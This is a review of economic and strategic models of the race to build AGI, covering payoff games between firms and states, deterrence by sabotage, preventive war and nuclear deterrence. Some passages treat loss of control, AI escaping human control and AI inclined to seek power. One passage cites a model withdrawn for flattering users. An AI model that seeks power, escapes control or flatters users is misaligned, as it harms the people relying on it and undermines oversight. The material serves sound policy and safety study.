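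A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 2, and the winner gains 1 if there is no catastrophe. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the winner. If a firm drops out while its rivals continue, its expected loss is still 1. If it stays in the race and has a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected loss is 0.875. The firm is therefore better off racing, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

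According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies might cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. In the later model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they can cut it further. This might explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company reduces the pressure on each to keep up, so a company can support it out of self-interest.

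Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. The extra resources make AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but when there are few, they may use them to make AGI safer as well as to build it sooner. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain, and the researchers also see a case for a cautious public project. It is hard to tell whether the real industry is above or below the number of firms at which the effect on safety reverses, since that depends on the value of AGI and the chance of catastrophe, and people disagree enormously about both.

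*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect with a different model. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. With more companies, each bears a smaller part, so each moves faster. This result holds if the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. But if each new company adds a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as others enter, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

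### One winner

In all these models, the developer that finishes first gets a large reward. Commentators on the legal site Lawfare object that AI competition has no finish line, because rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer new methods and AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers tied to an early leader. If they are right, the lasting economic dominance that RAND describes would be hard to achieve.

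In the Armstrong model, enmity depends partly on the value of second place. If a runner-up can copy the winner within months and still earn good profits, enmity is low and leaders can be more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a contract in which the winner promises to donate part of its profits. If enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and every team values the donations as much as its own success, enmity effectively falls to 0.5. A lead of 0.2 then allows a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the teams value the causes less and consider the donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity is 0.625 and the safety level is 0.32.

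Under many conditions, all the firms do better with the contract, especially when the race is dangerous. To get them to join, Bova and colleagues propose that the contract take effect only if every firm signs. Enforcing it might be harder, since a company with superintelligence could be powerful enough to ignore a court.

Publishing research could also reduce the value of being first. Gan finds that if every company released its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and companies would slow to the pace that was best for them jointly. Real open-weight releases share less and come later, so their effect would be much weaker.

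*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, particularly if their technologies are similar. But being first can also be a disadvantage because competitors can learn from the first firm's accidents, and firms may then wait too long. A firm can learn this way only from accidents it survives, so waiting makes more sense when the risk is a faulty customer-service agent than when it is a system that might escape control.

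### Safety at the expense of speed

In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit. Real precautions vary much more in how they affect a company's competitive position. A company that delays a release for three months of testing loses time. But work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might also improve the product, and stronger security could protect a company's lead by stopping a rival from stealing the weights. If many precautions also helped companies compete, competition would do less damage than the models imply.

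Gan distinguishes the effect of spending on safety from the effect of slowing down. In his example, three companies racing at full speed have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk to 53.6 percent. Having all three companies move at the same slower pace lowers it to 4.1 percent, because researchers have more time to learn before models become very capable. These numbers depend on assumptions about how fast people learn to make AI safe, a rate nobody has measured.

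Slower development isn't always safer. In Gan's model, if the danger came only from having a capable AI model in use, and not from training the next one, slower development would leave the world exposed for longer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a slower firm is safer, so their conclusions would be weaker if most of the danger came from AI models already in use.

### Customers who care about safety

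Gan leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs to isolate the incentive to go faster, and Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers. Companies that sell AI every day have more to lose from an unsafe product, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows that this can reverse the usual result. It models an AI provider and the firms that build on its technology. When those firms compete in safety, they generally invest more in it than they would if they coordinated to maximize the industry's profits. But competition also reduces profits, which leaves less money to invest, so more competition can raise or lower spending on safety.

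Han and colleagues' race model includes a simple form of customer pressure. In each round there is some chance that people find out a developer has ignored safety and refuse its product. In the long race, a high enough chance of this makes recklessness rare. In the short race, it changes neither the 33 percent nor the 78 percent limit, because losing 4 in sales matters little when the prize is worth 100 a round. Customers would therefore restrain a company that expects to compete for decades much more than one that expects to reach AGI next year.

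## Mathematical models of when rivals would slow down

An AGI disaster could ruin the developer that caused it and all its rivals, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. Game theorists disagree about whether this would make developers slow down voluntarily, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a rival does when one developer slows down.

### How a shared danger changes the game

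*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, each country chooses once whether to cooperate with the other or sabotage it. The payoffs are invented and make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries choose sabotage, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

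| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | With a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It sabotages, the rival cooperates | 4 | 2 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | −1 |
| It cooperates, the rival sabotages | 0 | −2 |

Root then adds the possibilities that an AGI breakthrough produces a "wonder weapon" that upsets the military balance, that the two countries play the game repeatedly, and that one strikes before the other gets its breakthrough. Each of these makes the competition fiercer and less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually helps people cooperate because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. Perhaps the threat of punishment deters little if a wonder weapon could end the rivalry first.

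Root also counts dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others, which could make it worthwhile to cooperate on nonproliferation. The last column of the table illustrates this by subtracting 2 from each country's payoff unless both cooperate. Cooperating is now better if the rival cooperates (3 against 2), but sabotage is still better if the rival sabotages (−1 against −2). Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other.

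Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the same four outcomes, in the same order.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger will not stop a race that is already under way. Two players are ready to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost, I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise there is a global disaster that costs each player D. If the second player gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

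Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. A player will deploy as soon as πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be. But deploying is worthwhile only if the leader's payoff is above zero. Tan calls the range of values between these two thresholds the suicide region.

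Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.8. A player will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although the leader expects a loss until it is worth 37.5. At a value of 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather lead. If D doubles to 200 and AGI is still worth 25, they expect to lose 30 and 40 respectively. Leading is still better by 10, but the upper end of the suicide region rises from 37.5 to 62.5. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the region without delaying deployment.

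A player who thinks its rival is careless will deploy even sooner. In the original example, if a player thinks its own AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.75 chance, it will deploy once AGI is worth 6.25. If D is 200, it will deploy at any value above zero. People who are very worried about a disaster could therefore be the most eager to race, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan thinks this describes the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified building AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

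*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another game-theoretic study, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas in the suicide-region model the rival is already speeding up.

Tan's players compare deploying only with letting the other side deploy, which leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. If both waited, each would get 0. If only one deployed, it would get −10 and its rival −20. If both rushed to deploy and were equally likely to be first, each would get −15 on average. This is a stag hunt again, since each side does better by waiting if its rival waits and by deploying if its rival deploys. The payoffs keep the same order throughout the suicide region, because there the leader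 always expects a loss and the follower always expects a bigger one.

Tan considers the effects of monitoring. A leader could wait if it saw that its rival was far from finishing. But if a player saw that its rival was about to finish, it might rush out an unsafe system in self-defense.

Tan also suggests changing the payoffs. Making the leader alone liable for twice D would raise the deployment point in the original example from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deploying AGI is worthwhile for the two players jointly. Giving the second player 40 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Because nobody could collect damages after an extinction, the leader would have to deposit the money beforehand and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that even a smaller sum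 would help.

### When pausing is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two self-interested states could both choose to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, each state either races or pauses temporarily to make the technology as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but it is less likely to. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

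In the model, a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster causes damage C, which can be more than 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Technological uncertainty is measured by σ. When σ is low, a small advantage in ability or speed nearly decides who wins.

For two equally capable states with C = 3, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these expected payoffs:

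| Outcome for one state | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.33 |
| Both race | −0.03 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.19 |

Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent, but the danger of disaster more than cancels the benefit. If its rival pauses, a state should therefore pause too. The general condition is:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1

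Here s is the safety level of a racing state, B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost it gets from racing, and P_lose is its chance of losing if both states make the same choice. In the example, s is 0.85, B is 1.5 and P_lose is 0.5, so C must be at least 1.59, meaning a disaster must be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good.

If the rival races, a state should pause only if C is at least 8.86. When C is below 1.59 both states race, and when it is above 8.86 both pause. Between those values, they pause only if they trust each other. If losing were less terrible, with W at 0.7, the two thresholds would fall to 0.81 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 would lower them to 0.76 and 2.2, because cutting corners would have less effect on who wins.

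A large lead can change the result. Suppose one state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state pauses even if its rival doesn't, and the rival races to take advantage.

The moratorium model differs from Tan's mainly in that holding back can reduce the danger, because the rival may pause as well. In Tan's model, if a player waits, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. This difference matters more than whether the winner takes everything. Even if a state that paused alone were certain to lose, a mutual pause between equals would be stable once C reached about 2.3.

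The two models also disagree about "warning shots", meaning serious accidents that people survive. In one of them, an accident that convinced governments that losing control would be worse than they had thought would increase C, and could move two states from racing to pausing. Tan expects warning shots to fail because they don't change the prize for winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite polls, open letters by researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks a disaster would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Most of the government actions are from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump has since cited the race with China as a reason for less regulation. Two of the team also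 work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The 15 percent risk is also a judgment, which the researchers made after looking at surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction was often about 5 percent and estimates of other very bad outcomes were higher. They also assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, and they expect a mutual pause to be harder to sustain with more than two states.

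### Choosing a speed at every moment

Companies can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that at every moment choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, which is below the firms' top speed.

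Both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the leader's capability is above the safety threshold. The risk doesn't fall as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it may rise. It persists during a pause until the threshold catches up. To avoid it altogether, the firms have to "pace", which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

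A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, which is smaller. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces alone gives up (1 − g)α, because it loses its own extra growth while its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh's main result compares these amounts with the effective hazard, λ^eff, which is the constant risk that would be as bad for racing firms as the real, possibly rising one:

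- If λ^eff < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting pacing is impossible.
- If λ^eff is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can both persist.
- If λ^eff > (1 − g)α, pacing can persist and permanent racing can't.

In an invented example, full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 70 percent a year, its rival's full-speed progress lowers them by 60 percent, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms pace, each loses 5 percentage points of annual profit growth, while a firm that paces alone loses 35. Firms will therefore always race if the hazard is below 5 percent a year, and permanent racing is ruled out only if the hazard is above 35 percent.

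If the hazard is 8 percent a year and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent, pacing together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit and racing together is worth 7.7 times. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever should race too. The range in which firms can get stuck racing is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other.

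In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small head start would lose only about 1.5 percent of its expected profits by slowing until its rival caught up and then racing again. That loss is enough to make it keep racing. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

The threat of a future race can sustain an agreement between two firms to slow down. Each firm goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either breaks the agreement, both race forever. At moderate levels of risk, this threat is credible because a firm whose rival is racing does best by racing too.

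Starting late makes restraint harder. A leader slightly above the safety threshold can pause until safety catches up, but one too far above it keeps racing because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and spending too long in danger. Faster safety research helps, partly because firms that match its pace give up less growth. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

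In this model, unlike Tan's, a bigger danger can stop a race, because a firm that slows down can change what its rival does and lower the risk for both. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and a slowdown would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to the public.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies often have stronger models in the lab than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms whose progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. If the delay were a year, a firm could race secretly for that year before its rival could respond, and it would keep the lead it gained.

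Using the same invented growth and discount rates and a constant hazard whenever capability is above the threshold, their formula gives the longest delay at which two firms can keep pacing:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing is impossible |
| 6% | About 4 months |
| 8% | About 11 months |
| 20% | About 4.5 years |
| 35% or more | Any delay |

Companies could therefore benefit from an arrangement that revealed their internal progress sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the testing organization METR, inside each company. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information about rivals sometimes made a race more dangerous, but each team chose its level of safety only once. Firms that can adjust their behavior as they learn about rivals can use this information in ways those teams could not.

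### Why companies go too fast

Gan divides the excess speed of a race between two causes. The first, which he calls the contest, is that arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. The second, the hazard externality, is that each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

In his example, three racing companies take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

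Gan expresses the pressure to race as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. For a racing company it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under the common rule, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent.

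| Three companies | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality eliminates only 39 percent, and the average of the two is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates will take the same risk for a prize a third as large.

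One company can't reduce the risk much alone. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the one achieved when the common rule binds everyone. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed. Even a common rule would lower the risk only to 47 percent if it could delay the end of the period by at most a year.

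Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh, partly because the companies in his model choose one level of research for the whole period. So they can't promise to slow down only while their rivals do, or threaten to speed up if someone cheats.

He also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. He therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be to explain this behavior, without measuring its actual strength. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a much weaker contest would explain the same behavior. The contest's average share of the difference in risk then falls to 44 percent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed behavior.

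### Inputs that nobody can measure yet

The probability of disaster affects nearly every result, and researchers can't estimate it from past cases because there haven't been any. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, but his main example uses 75 percent. The harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning is just as uncertain, and estimating it requires a moral judgment about how much a government should value lives in other countries. Tan acknowledges that neither the chance of safe AGI nor the harm from ruin can be observed.

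Fudenberg and Koh's g is also hard to measure, because safety and capability have no common scale. Researchers can count alignment papers or score models on safety tests, but neither would show how capable a model could safely be. Someone who thinks current models are already well above the safety threshold would expect restraint to be much harder than someone who thinks they are below it would.

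The value of second place is somewhat easier to study. Economists could estimate α and β for today's products from how much revenue AI companies lose when a competitor releases a better model. Those estimates might be badly wrong for AGI, especially if there is an intelligence explosion.

The delay before rivals learn of a company's progress is probably the easiest input to measure. An evaluator with access to a company's internal models could record when each one reached a given level of capability and compare that with its release date. But a government doing the same for a rival state would probably have to rely on spies, unless the two had agreed to inspections.

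## Strategic analyses of war, sabotage and loss of control

Game theorists can calculate when racing is in a state's interest only after someone has estimated how valuable winning is, how bad losing is and how a rival can respond. Strategic analysts argue about those estimates, mostly by comparing AGI with nuclear weapons.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still get it first, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break this kind of argument into four assumptions:

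- Someone can build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would abolish free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent.
- A rival is already racing to AGI or probably will.

Supporters also argue that AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so delaying it would delay these benefits. Researchers may need more capable models to learn how to align them, so slowing development could also slow safety work.

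Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI could come soon and that it matters who controls it. But the winner of the race to AGI might not keep its political system. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States.

The assumption about decisive advantage is more doubtful. If each advance in AI is fairly small, a state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A 15-level lead would be hard to gain because rivals can train on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. On a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-funded state spies, AI companies generally rank at two or three. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap quickly, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case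 no country would have the advantage. These arguments aren't conclusive, because AI might help companies improve their security, and a stolen model is worth less if the leader replaces it a month later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that a race to AGI had begun by 2025. They note that governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. The evidence on China's aims has since become more mixed. Their more lasting point is that a rival's decision to race depends partly on what you do.

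They summarize the dispute with invented payoffs, and only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter. The dangers of a mutual race lower its payoff from 2 to 1, and doubts about decisive advantage lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3.

| Outcome for one state | The case for racing | With the dangers of a mutual race | With doubts about decisive advantage as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
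| It races, the rival doesn't | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense, because racing still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races. A state that couldn't influence its rival should therefore race. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60. So their case depends heavily on how much influence each state has over the other.

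They also suggest that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. This would further lower the value of a mutual race, but also the value of holding back, since a rival racing alone could also cause extinction.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

The first of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe is that the United States could be overtaken. It could even lose to a rival that joined the race because the United States had talked of one.

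The second danger is war, because automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was falling further behind might even let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to automate part of that decision, is a precedent.

States can count each other's missiles and planes but not their AI capabilities, and a hidden cyberattack might already have disabled weapons that one side was relying on. Two countries could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. Taiwan is an obvious place for this to happen, given its chip factories and disputed status.

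The third danger is loss of control. A race draws people away from safety research and encourages secrecy, and the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of those programs probably lacked the computing power needed to compete at today's frontier.

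Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing could undermine safety research. Researchers try to raise the level of capability that developers can handle safely, while developers keep building more capable AI models. Safety tests can show that an AI model has crossed the safe limit, but this helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if a race makes developers replace AI models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each one.

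This partly answers the claim that safety research needs frontier models, since researchers can need better models without needing them sooner. The answer is weaker if AI systems end up doing most of the safety research, because better models would then speed up that work too. But developers under pressure would probably assign most of their AI systems to building the next model.

Aschenbrenner replied that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by pausing to work on alignment before its rival catches up. Rendall and colleagues object that the country must first gain that lead without provoking an attack, and must then want to pause. The Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

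Solving alignment wouldn't remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A small group could misuse an obedient AGI. A rival could start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed. Competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they no longer had any real power. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time to negotiate, and faster AI progress would do little to speed up the negotiations.

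### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it, and that states are rational and put their survival first.

If both premises are true, a state losing the race has a strong reason to attack before a rival wins. Racing also raises the risk of losing control of the AI, which would be especially dangerous because the AI could defeat any army. If the winner keeps control, whoever runs its project has enough power to undermine liberal democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable.

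Several points in this argument are open to dispute. For example, a state that wants AGI for economic growth and doesn't expect a decisive military advantage hasn't accepted the first premise. It avoids the trap, but it also has less reason to hurry.

It is also uncertain whether fear would lead to war, because a state that puts survival first might fear nuclear retaliation more than a rival's superintelligence. Loss of control follows from the two premises only if superintelligence is also hard to align, which someone who supports racing may reject.

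A government confident of controlling its AI might also prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, even if most of its citizens didn't. That would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, as in the simplest of Root's games.

Trust would be easier if each state could check what the other was doing. A summary of *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would meet the conditions under which inspections have worked in the past, because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few connections with the rest of the economy.

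Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about arms control for AI in general. They contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research center. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring separate hardware.

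Katzke and Futerman's optimism is more justified for a secret government project than for the companies now trying to build AGI. Those companies sell chatbots and coding tools based on their frontier models, so an attempt at superintelligence might look much like work on the next product. Inspectors might do better to monitor chips. Miles Brundage, another contributor, notes that each chip can do only so many calculations a second. A country could account for most of its computing power, leaving only a little that it might have used secretly.

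### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, as an alternative to both racing and trust. The name comes from the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, no state would try to build superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. Rivals could threaten anything from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with military strikes as a last resort. Hendrycks and his coauthors think that making these threats would cost a state less than an all-out race and would be more likely to protect it.

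Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. A state practicing MAIM therefore has to know what its rival is building and how close it is to finishing.

It is hard for a state to tell whether a rival is training a dangerously capable AI system. The rival might hide its work, or the state might attack a data center that it wrongly believed was training such a system. Detection would become harder as algorithms and chips improved and developers learned to spread training across many sites. Eventually a developer might not need a large data center at all, which would leave no obvious target to threaten.

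An attack would also be hard to time. An early one would look like aggression against an ordinary business, but by the time the danger was obvious, the rival's AI might be able to defend against one. Deterrence also works only if each government already believes that the other will act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a warning from nuclear history that someone always fails to receive the message.

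Their most serious objection concerns escalation. Sabotage is less dangerous than a missile strike, but AI could make sabotage harder by finding and fixing security holes. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state could keep up the threat only by being ready to fire missiles at a nuclear power. States might also train AI systems to outmaneuver rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power for themselves. Governments would probably want such systems anyway.

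Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence outright. Even a temporary slowdown would give researchers and governments more time, and a race carries its own risk of nuclear war. They can't say which risk is greater. MAIM makes most sense as an emergency measure, when a state has strong evidence that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage and has no agreement to fall back on.

### Preventive attack

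A state might attack a rival's AI program even if it had never announced a policy of deterrence, though Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it would. Most politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might lead a state to take a similar risk.

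Karl Mueller of RAND separates the motive for an attack from the decision to attack. AI might frighten leaders or make them overconfident, but they would still have to conclude that force was worth the risk. Mueller thinks both the motive and the decision would depend more on what leaders believed about AGI than on what it could do. An American official who promised that AGI would bring permanent dominance could therefore give Beijing a reason to attack, even if the promise was false.

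Mueller also raises the possibility that a state with AGI would attack those behind it to preserve its lead, citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. He suggests, too, that China might have no interest in stopping American progress. It could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, copy them, and try to put them to better use. Sabotage would then deprive China of research it hoped to obtain.

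Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack:

- A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed by protecting or hiding its AI facilities and keeping spare capacity. It has to pay for this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Some attacks would cost so little that a state might try them even with a poor chance of success.
- It can threaten to retaliate. This works best against an obvious attack, such as a missile strike. It works less well against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible.
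- It can offer reassurance, such as openness about its AI or a share of the technology, so that a rival gains more by leaving it alone.

These methods can interfere with each other. Secrecy, for example, protects a facility from attack but makes the project look more threatening and makes it harder to reassure rivals.

### Speed and uncertainty

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress towards AGI would shorten the dangerous period. She also expects AGI to help prevent wars by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments could each run their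 own simulations using shared assumptions and formats.

Her argument assumes that governments and competing companies can see some evidence of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival kept secrets. She also compares fast, open development mainly with slow, secret development. Slow, open development would also reduce uncertainty and leave more time for safety work, so most of the benefit she describes seems to come from openness rather than speed.

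Brundage considers speed dangerous in itself. One of his fears is a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can intervene. In 2025 he argued that competition was already leading companies to cut corners. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted a few days to a few weeks. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but companies were still releasing models with faults they could have found. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much.

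Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Speeding up development is much less alarming if it would otherwise take 30 years rather than two. Both want more openness, though Brundage thinks it will require common safety standards, inspections and penalties such as losing access to chips.

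### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

The political scientist James Fearon challenges the assumption that AGI would bring decisive military advantage. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks this would still be true if the invader had AGI.

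A state could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation only by destroying nearly all its enemy's weapons at once or building an almost perfect defense. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. The enemy could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find ways to deliver them that avoided missile defenses. AGI might improve the attacker's odds, but it couldn't make the attacker confident of success.

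Fearon argues that the stronger side usually wins a conventional war, but he compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The country that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If he is right, there is less reason to race to build AGI or to attack a rival that is ahead.

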